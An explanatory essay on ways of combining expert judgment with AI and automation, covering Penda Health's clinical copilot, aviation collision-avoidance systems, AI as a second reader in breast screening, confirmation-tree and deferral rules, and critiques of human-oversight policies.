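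Much depended on whether clinicians acted on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved and, for comparison, ran the model silently for clinicians without the tool. At first the share was between 35% and 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help others, and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. It had also fixed delays in the software. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the other, and the reduction in treatment errors rose to 13%.

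OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) concludes that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor." OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events at Penda supports the claim, at least for this tool. Most of the improvement came from raising the share of true alarms that people act on (a in the residual-error formula), while the model stayed the same.

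### Fewer errors on paper and better health

The physicians on the panel read the notes but did not see the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes because the tool prompted them to fill gaps. By the end of the study, their notes averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but did not record the answer would look careless to a reviewer, and a reminder to record it would improve the rating without changing the patient's care. The reduction in wrong medications is harder to explain by better note-taking, because a prescription is part of the care itself.

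When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (8% versus 12%), perhaps because they had expected a prescription and got one.

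Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial to test whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They published it in June 2026, and WEMU reported on it in July. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Independent physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

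Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so neither result shows that patients benefited. The "23% decrease" in treatment failures that WEMU reported is the adjusted figure. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. At one clinic, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 in the control group.

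The trial does not show that the tool is useless either. The researchers planned it on the optimistic assumption that the tool would halve the rate of treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Treatment failures are rare in primary care, where most people who come in with a cough, for example, recover whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would therefore need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

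As in the earlier study, the records improved. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high for visits with the tool as for visits without it. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, both of which should have improved if the tool had changed practice broadly.

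One reason may be that clinicians often did not follow good advice. The same physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), which evaluated a similar tool in African primary care, likewise found that the risk in the clinician's first notes was fully removed in only 8.0% of encounters.

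The Kenyan evidence supports the claim that clinicians' recorded decisions improve when a language model checks them, but it doesn't show whether patients become healthier. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o, which is now old, but a better model will not help much if clinicians fully follow its advice in only a fifth of cases.

### Machines that give orders or take over

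So far the machine has only advised. In aviation, some machines give orders that crews must follow, and a few take control.

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come too close. It first alerts its own crew to the other aircraft. If the danger remains, it instructs the crew to climb or descend, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. This protects against mistakes by the controller as well as the pilots, but it works best if both crews obey.

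On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were heading towards each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller's instruction and the cargo crew followed their system's, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

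The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if everyone had followed the controller, or if everyone had followed the collision avoidance system. The danger came from having two authorities and no rule that both crews understood the same way. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller says otherwise. The system takes priority because, in the last half-minute before a collision, it has fresher data than the controller and has coordinated its orders with the other aircraft. The controller may not know that the system has issued orders. Controllers still direct traffic the rest of the time.

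The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters goes further and takes control of the aircraft. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground and the pilot does not react, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up.

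Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a cautious system would interfere constantly, and pilots would want it switched off. The designers of the collision-avoidance system therefore made preventing collisions a lower priority than doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system waits until almost the last moment when recovery is still possible, and the pilot can override it.

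Waiting also filters out needless interventions. Most alarms are false when errors are rare, and an alert pilot rarely flies into the ground. But an alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up before that last moment, so a pilot who has not done so is probably in trouble. The delay also limits the protection, because a system that waits this long has little margin if its map or prediction is wrong.

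Few decisions in medicine have these features. When a radiologist calls a mammogram normal, nothing in the radiologist's behavior shows whether the reading is right, and no physical deadline reveals a mistake. The machine also has no equivalent of pulling up, which is nearly always safe. Recalling every woman the software flags would lead to more needless biopsies. A second radiologist can look at the images the next day, so there is little reason to let the machine overrule the first.

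### What being watched does to the expert

Tennis offers unusually good evidence on how experts respond to a machine that can expose their mistakes, because cameras record where each ball landed. Under Hawk-Eye review, a player could challenge a call and the camera system would settle it. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog and colleagues (2024) compared umpiring decisions with and without the review, using the umpires' original calls, before any correction.

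With review in place, umpires called balls in 49.0% of the time, up from 42.8%, after adjustment for other differences. Near the line, they made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and more on balls that had landed out. One plausible reason the threat of correction had this effect is that a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so reversing it is more disruptive and embarrassing than reversing a wrong "in" call, after which play continues. The study compares tournaments before and after they adopted the system, so other changes in umpiring could have contributed.

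A medical safety net could have a similar effect. The German alert appears only when a radiologist calls an examination normal. A radiologist who dislikes being contradicted could avoid the alert by calling more examinations suspicious, which would send more false alarms to the conference. PRAIM gives little sign of this. After adjustment, 112.7 examinations per 1,000 went to a conference in the AI group and 111.1 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the "normal" tag may have offset this effect by making radiologists more willing to clear tagged examinations.

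Clinicians at Penda may have learned from being monitored. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned which phrases in the notes prevent the pop-up, especially once managers began to compare their rates. The physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was real. Agweyu and colleagues worry that long reliance on such a tool could instead erode skill.

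Monitoring doctors also creates a record. If a patient is harmed and sues, a court may learn that the software raised an alarm and the doctor dismissed it. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, between 53% and nearly 75% found a breach of duty, depending on the part AI had played in the case. Doctors mindful of such reactions may accept doubtful alerts to protect themselves. That would raise b, the share of false alarms that people heed, and expose patients to needless tests and treatment.

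### Alert fatigue and the replies to it

The most common practical objection to machine monitors is alert fatigue, the tendency to stop reading alerts after seeing too many. It undermines the argument that a machine need interrupt only when it disagrees, because a machine that disagrees often will still interrupt often. The German software alerted radiologists in fewer than 1% of examinations, while nearly half of visits at Penda began with a red alert.

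The usual reply is to raise the threshold for flagging a case. In the Hungarian simulation, a stricter threshold cut flagged cases by 61% but missed one of the 11 additional cancers. A hospital might well accept that trade-off if it kept radiologists attentive to the remaining flags, but the woman whose cancer was missed could reasonably object.

Penda's experience shows that a higher threshold addresses only part of the problem, because correct alerts can be tiring too. In early testing, the tool raised red alerts whenever a clinician left out parts of the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable by textbook standards, but busy clinics could not take histories thorough enough to satisfy all of them. Penda relaxed the rule and kept the red alert for omissions such as missing vital signs. It also told the model which tests its clinics could not perform, so that the tool would stop recommending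 them.

The timing of alerts also matters. When an alert arrived only as the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had often already explained the treatment and was reluctant to take it back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Engineers also found that acknowledging one red alert could start another check on half-finished notes and cause another pop-up, so they changed the trigger. Clinicians needed the green tick too, because without it they waited to see whether an alert was coming.

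Most clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved as the study went on. The tenth who ignored the most alerts improved at first but then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged from the tool. Active coaching lasted only seven weeks, too short to show whether the other clinicians would keep reading the pop-ups once their managers stopped comparing their rates.

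## The view that judgments should be made separately and combined by a rule

Supporters of a third view would have the expert and the AI system judge each case separately, commit to their answers and only then compare them. If a question has two possible answers and the two disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreement reveals an error without anyone having to notice it unaided. By contrast, an expert who checks a machine has to find the mistake in an answer that is already on the screen, and one who receives an alert has to decide whether to admit a mistake.

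Suppose two readers each judge 80% of cases correctly and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of cases. When they agree, they will be wrong only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for either reader alone. A clerk with no medical training could pick out the disagreements for a second look. But comparing the judgments does not show which reader is wrong, and it cannot catch the 4% of cases that both get wrong.

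Supporters of this view want to settle disagreements with a rule fixed in advance. Without one, the more senior or confident reader tends to win. A rule also lets an organisation choose how many false alarms it will accept to avoid a miss, instead of leaving that choice to each pair of readers.

### Double reading and the two-person rule

Double reading in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) works this way, with radiologists or specially trained radiographers as the two readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of choosing cases for arbitration. Some centres send only the cases on which the readers disagree, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall, even if both do.

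The two readings are often less separate than the theory requires. At four of the five screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. A second reader who knows that a colleague has cleared a mammogram may look at it less carefully, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

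The two-person rule is stricter, because nothing happens unless both people consent. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, and many hospitals require two nurses to confirm a dose of chemotherapy before either gives it. The AI Act likewise requires two people to confirm a biometric match. The rule guards against malice as well as error. It suits actions that are hard to undo and can safely wait, but it works poorly when the danger lies in failing to act.

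### Three ways to combine two answers

The table compares the possible rules for 10,000 hypothetical women, 100 of whom have cancer. Each reader, including the third, flags 80% of cancers (sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy women (specificity). The readers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 80% | 95% | 20 | 495 |
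| Recall if either reader says so | 96% | 90.3% | 4 | 965 |
| Recall only if both agree | 64% | 99.8% | 36 | 25 |
| Send disagreements to a third reader | 89.6% | 99.3% | 10 | 72 |

Recalling a woman when either reader flags her misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms, and requiring both readers to agree does the reverse. Only arbitration by a third reader reduces both errors compared with a single reader, and it requires about 970 extra readings. Compared with arbitration, the "either" rule finds about six more cancers and recalls about 890 more healthy women, or roughly 140 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless recall does.

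Real readers tend to miss the same faint tumours, so the table overstates how many cancers the "either" rule and arbitration would find. It understates how many the "both" rule would find, because readers who miss the same tumours also flag the same ones. The table also assumes that the third reader does as well on disputed cases as on the rest, although disputed cases are probably harder.

Real arbitration has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Warren and colleagues took two readers' original decisions on past mammograms and had pairs of experienced readers arbitrate them anew. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have recalled 6.4% of those without cancer. Arbitration reduced this to 3.6%, or about 635 fewer women. It also missed about 23 cancers that one of the readers had flagged, 15 of which were found only after the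 screening round.

Readers also seem to adapt to the rule. At the other centre, where every recall went to arbitration, 11.2% of women without cancer were flagged by at least one reader, nearly twice the share at the first centre. After arbitration, the shares at the two centres were almost identical. Warren and colleagues attribute the initial difference to the arbitration practices, which makes sense, since readers may recall more freely if they know a panel will review every recall. A programme that changes its rule should therefore expect its readers to change how readily they recall women.

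### When a group beats its best member

Combining separate judgments is usually more accurate than relying on the average individual. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' separate readings of mammograms by majority vote and by two quorum rules, which recall a patient when support for recall reaches a set level. Each rule detected more cancers and produced fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that pooling diagnoses improved accuracy in groups as small as two, and that accuracy kept rising up to groups of nine. Groups of nonspecialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields.

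A hospital that knows who its best reader is could let that person decide alone, so it needs to know whether a group would do better. Kurvers and colleagues tested this in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. Simulated groups beat their best member when the doctors were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for images of the lower spine.

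If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If one is instead right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 89% of the time, less often than the best doctor alone, because the two weaker doctors can outvote the strong one.

Votes also throw away information about how sure each person is. Bahrami and colleagues studied what happens when people share it, in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010). Pairs of volunteers separately judged which of two brief displays contained a faint target, and if they disagreed they talked it over and gave a joint answer. In the model that best fitted the results, each person's confidence is the strength of the evidence they saw divided by the noise in their own perception. The pair adds up the two confidences and goes with the stronger side. If s₁ and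 s₂ are the two people's sensitivities to the difference between the displays, then:

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally sensitive people do about 41% better together than either alone. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the better one's sensitivity. Below that, talking makes the joint answer worse than the better member's own. This happens because a poor observer can feel as sure as a good one, and the pair gives their confidence equal weight. If the two knew how reliable each was and weighted their evidence accordingly, the pair would never do worse than its better member.

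These results suggest that in a group where a machine has one of the votes, a machine much weaker than the experts would make the group's decisions worse, as would experts much weaker than the machine.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a simple rule for including a machine:

1. A human and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer.
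2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second human decides.

At least one human therefore approves every final decision. The closest all-human equivalent is a majority vote in which a third person votes only if the first two disagree.

The tree can reach a right answer in three ways. The first human and the machine may both be right, or one of them may be right and the second human sides with that one. Let h be the accuracy of each human and m the accuracy of the machine. If errors are unrelated, the probabilities of the three routes add up to:

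accuracy of the tree = h² + 2h(1 − h)m

The cost, measured in human judgments per case, is one plus the probability that the first human and the machine disagree. For humans who are right 80% of the time, the formulas give these results:

| Decision rule | Accuracy | Human judgments per case |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of humans | 89.6% | 2.32 |
| Tree, machine 70% accurate | 86.4% | 1.38 |
| Tree, machine 80% accurate | 89.6% | 1.32 |
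| Tree, machine 85% accurate | 91.2% | 1.29 |
| Tree, machine 95% accurate | 94.4% | 1.23 |

The tree matches the human majority when the machine is as accurate as one human, and beats it when the machine is more accurate. But with the most accurate machine in the table, the tree does slightly worse than the machine alone. For these humans, the tree improves on the machine only if the machine is right less than about 94% of the time, and that range shrinks when errors overlap.

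Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing sets of human and machine decisions: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, and one each on deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The tree was more accurate than the human majority in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majority votes of up to 15 people.

The tree was also less accurate than the machine alone in all six sets. This considerably weakens the case for the tree if accuracy is the only goal, but Berger and colleagues defend it partly on other grounds, such as accountability and the risk that a machine fails unexpectedly. The tests combined decisions that people had already made, so no second human knew that a case was in dispute. Only the skin cancer sets used experts, while the others relied mostly on people recruited online.

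Another advantage is that a hospital can adjust the whole group's decisions by changing the machine's threshold, without retraining its doctors. At one extreme, the machine labels every case positive and the tree becomes the "either" rule, since one human's yes is enough. At the other, it labels every case negative and both humans must say yes, as under the two-person rule. The hospital can choose any setting in between.

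### Physicians and language models in one group

Most diagnostic questions have more than two possible answers, so two parties can disagree and both be wrong. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, developed a rule for this situation. They used 2,133 written cases from an online medical training platform, with 40,762 sets of physicians' diagnoses, and asked each of five language models for its five most likely diagnoses in each case.

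Software first matched different names for the same disease to a standard medical vocabulary. Each physician's or model's first choice then earned one point, the second choice half a point, the third choice a third of a point, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on past accuracy, using one weight for all physicians and a separate weight for each model. They then added up the points for each diagnosis and ranked the diagnoses by their totals.

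Suppose a physician with a weight of 0.5 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second, and a model with a weight of 0.6 lists pneumonia first and the clot third. Pneumonia scores 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85, and the clot scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The combined list has pneumonia first but still includes the clot, so a doctor can still rule it out.

The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, yet adding one physician to any model improved the result. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. A physician and a model were also less likely to make the same wrong first choice than two models were.

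The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. The best of them gained the least from adding physicians, so a current model might gain even less. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded very rare and very ordinary illnesses. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller benefits in practice. No physician treated a patient based on the combined list.

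### Google's AI as the second reader

Double reading is an obvious place to use AI, because the software can replace the second reader without changing the rest of the process. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this using the 115,973 NHS mammograms on which Google's AI had flagged more cancers than the first human reader.

Replacing the second reader with the AI cut ordinary human readings from 249,916 to 133,943. But the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a second human had, so arbitrations rose from 7,740 to 12,408. If each arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, as the researchers assumed, total reading time fell by 32%.

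At services that arbitrate every recall, the detection rate rose by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The human and the AI flagged 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had flagged. But the researchers counted these cancers before arbitration, so they measured how many would have reached the arbitrators, not how many would have been diagnosed.

The researchers also connected the AI to two London services with 12 screening sites, where it read 9,266 new mammograms without affecting anyone's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from about 2016, and by 2023 both the equipment and the readers' habits had changed. In the first two weeks the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. In a working programme, this would have sent the arbitrators a large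 number of false alarms.

The researchers raised the threshold to bring the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The AI's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, and to 10% at the second, which did not, since the human rate there was 4.7%. They had to use recall rates because it takes years to learn which cancers a screening programme has missed. Recall rates can show that an AI flags too many cases, but not whether it flags the right ones.

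### How arbitrators treated the AI's recalls

Warren and colleagues added the missing arbitration step. They used mammograms from 45,602 women at two of the same services, and 22 experienced readers worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases. The earlier opinions came from two humans in some cases and from a human and the AI in others. The arbitrators looked at the images before they saw those opinions.

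After arbitration, the gain in detection almost disappeared. The process with AI found 49.2% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, and the process with two humans found 48.0%. Specificity was also nearly the same, at 96.8% and 96.5%. AI could apparently replace the second reader without making screening worse, but it did not help the programme find cancers earlier.

The loss was greatest among cancers found after the original screening, between rounds or at the next round. Before arbitration, the human and the AI had flagged about a third of these cancers, and two humans had flagged about 14%. Arbitration reduced these shares to about 8% and 6%, respectively. In all, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI.

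Critics of this arrangement could say that the arbitrators sided with their human colleagues over the AI, and the figures partly support this. When both readers were human, about 41% of the later cancers that at least one of them had flagged were still flagged after arbitration. When one of the readers was the AI, only about 25% were. The arbitrators knew which opinion came from the AI, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" it.

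Less troubling explanations are possible, though. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 false recalls by the AI, so about 96% of their overrulings were correct. In 36 of the 84 correct recalls for which the researchers knew the tumour's location, the AI had marked only the wrong places. An arbitrator who dismisses a harmless spot has made a reasonable decision, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere in the breast. Three-quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which only the arbitrators could compare with the new ones.

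The display left out confidence, which Bahrami's pairs relied on. The arbitrators saw boxes around suspicious areas but not the AI's scores, so a near-certain finding looked the same as a marginal one. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box, or recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. The second proposal would have caught some of the 93 cancers only if the AI had been very confident about them, and many were faint.

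A programme could also hide who gave each opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* shows that this is feasible. For half of the cases, second readers reviewed a first reader's marks without knowing whether they came from a radiologist or an AI. Hiding the source would remove loyalty to colleagues as a motive, but it would also keep useful information from arbitrators, such as the fact that the AI ignores earlier images.

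Another approach is to change the arbitrators' instructions. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two humans first read each mammogram and settled any disagreement without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would recall, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed the case, instructed to recall her even for subtle changes that might be malignant. This gives the AI's recommendation to recall more weight than an ordinary arbitrator might, and should find more early cancers but also cause more false alarms.

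### Cost and delay

Separate judgment takes more work because two parties must judge every case in full. Replacing one person with AI reduces the human work but shifts some of it to arbitration. At the NHS centre that arbitrated only disagreements, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. In services that allow radiographers to read mammograms but not to arbitrate, AI would save radiographers' time but take up more time from radiologists, who are in short supply. The software also could not process the images of 8.7% of women, for example because they had breast implants, and those women would still need two human readers.

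Small clinics such as Penda Health's may have nobody to settle a disagreement between a clinician and an AI system, so a rule that sends disputes to a second clinician would require them to hire one or wait for one. AI advice is cheaper, although clinicians often ignore it.

In screening, an extra day for arbitration makes little difference to a tumour that has grown for years. In the London trial, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading came about two days later. In an emergency, however, there may be no time for a third opinion, as happened over Überlingen. Aviation therefore gives the collision avoidance system priority over the controller. This is still a fixed rule for combining two judgments, but it gives up the benefit of a third.

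## The view that work should be divided instead of checked

Supporters of a fourth view think that having an expert and a machine both judge every case wastes effort, and that having a person approve the machine's answers one by one is even worse. They would decide in advance which work the machine can do reliably, leave that work to it, and give experts the rest.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

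In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 require a person to keep discretion over the decision, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and to do better. Green argues that most research contradicts this assumption. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favoured release.

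Green's second step is that even when a safeguard written into law doesn't work, it can let an agency adopt a tool that the public would otherwise reject, because a person will have the final say. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when deciding sentences. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases, so it required a list of warnings to accompany each score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use a score that may never do so.

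Oversight also shifts blame onto front-line staff, as Elish observed of other automated systems. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use such a system are more responsible for the arrest than the officers who trusted it.

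Green doesn't conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised. He proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open tests:

- If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should make most or all of the decisions. Too much human involvement could make them worse.
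- If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that still wanted human oversight would have to show that it works through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the oversight after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

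The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Green cites the Allegheny County study, in which call workers often resisted faulty risk scores, and he accepts that better designs could help somewhat. Most of his examples also come from courts and policing, where the right answer is often disputed. But the proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works without testing it. Its drawback is delay, which matters more if the algorithm would have made better decisions than the officials it was meant to help.

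### Role separation in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol made a related case for radiology in a 2025 editorial, arguing that radiologists use AI advice badly. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that they sometimes defer too much to the software and sometimes dismiss its correct findings, a mistake he calls automation neglect. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) quotes him saying the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

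Their remedy is to separate roles, either by stage of the work or by type of case. For instance, software might collect the patient's history before a radiologist reads the scan. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes case allocation, in which a department sorts scans by complexity and clarity. AI handles some, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. A radiologist who never sees the AI's answer cannot defer to it or wrongly dismiss it, so role separation removes both problems from work that only one of them handles, though both could still occur in the shared cases.

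The editorial contains no test of its argument, and Rajpurkar did not claim that AI was ready to take over. He told RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal, that the turning point would come when AI could competently handle the range of tasks that a senior medical resident does. He also suggested that independent bodies might certify such systems, so that part of the checking would be done on the product instead of on each scan.

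### When people and AI do worse together

The best-known evidence for dividing work comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments. It compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, a demanding standard.

On average, the combinations did modestly worse than the better party alone, although people usually add a second party to improve performance. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.39. If performance follows a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

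The average matters less here than whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, combining them with the AI improved on their results, and when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse. This suggests giving the AI sole charge of the work it does better and letting experts use its help on the work they do better. However, the difference was found between experiments, not between easy and hard cases within one job, so using it to divide a single hospital's scans is a guess. The experiments also tested systems from 2024 or earlier. Newer AI outperforms people at more tasks, so adding people would make the results worse on more of them, unless people have also become better at using AI.

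### How to divide the cases

The simplest way to divide the work is to set a score threshold. The software estimates how likely each scan is to be abnormal, clears those that score below the threshold and sends the rest to a radiologist. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 scans are easy, and that the software gets 0.5% of these wrong and the radiologist 1%. On the 3,000 hard scans, the software gets 10% wrong and the radiologist 6%.

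| Scans | Errors if the machine decides all | Errors if the expert decides all | Errors if they divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 easy | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| 3,000 hard | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| All 10,000 | 335 | 250 | 215 |

Dividing the work gives the fewest errors and spares the expert 70% of the reading, even though neither the expert nor the software checks the other. But the table assumes perfect sorting, and the same software both sorts and reads the scans. If it mistakes a tumour for normal tissue, it will tend to give the scan a low score, so the expert probably won't see it. Suppose 300 hard scans end up in the easy pile and the software misreads 100 of them with high confidence. If the expert would have misread only 18, the total rises from 215 errors to 297, and the hospital would have done better to let the expert read everything.

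A threshold also ignores how well the expert would do. Researchers have therefore developed algorithms that learn when to defer. They train these on past cases for which they have the true answer and the expert's answer, so that the algorithm can estimate both parties' chances of error on a new case. If m is the machine's chance of being wrong, h the expert's, and c the cost of the expert's time expressed on the same scale, the algorithm follows this rule:

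the machine decides if m ≤ h + c; otherwise the expert decides

For example, the machine might have a 10% chance of being wrong on each of two scans, with c set at 2 percentage points. A threshold would treat the two scans alike, but the algorithm also takes account of the expert's error rate. If the expert would misread scans like the first 4% of the time, the algorithm defers to the expert, because 10 is more than 4 plus 2. If the second scan has a faint pattern that the expert misreads 20% of the time, the machine keeps it.

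The rule depends on accurate estimates. To make them, a hospital needs many past answers from its own experts, and those answers become outdated when staff change. Experts who receive only the difficult scans may also perform differently from experts who read those scans among hundreds of ordinary ones. And the algorithm may fail to defer on a disease absent from its training data, where an expert would be most useful.

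### One reader or two in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a cautious division of work, using AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The comparison group had standard double reading without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result for 105,915 women.

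Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less screen reading and detected 29% more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. The main question was whether the lighter reading led to more interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

The trial doesn't establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, though some coverage presented that ratio as a benefit. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), for example, reported that AI-supported screening achieved "a 12 percent reduction in interval cancer rates". The margin of uncertainty runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. It narrowly met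 that standard, since the upper limit was 18%.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

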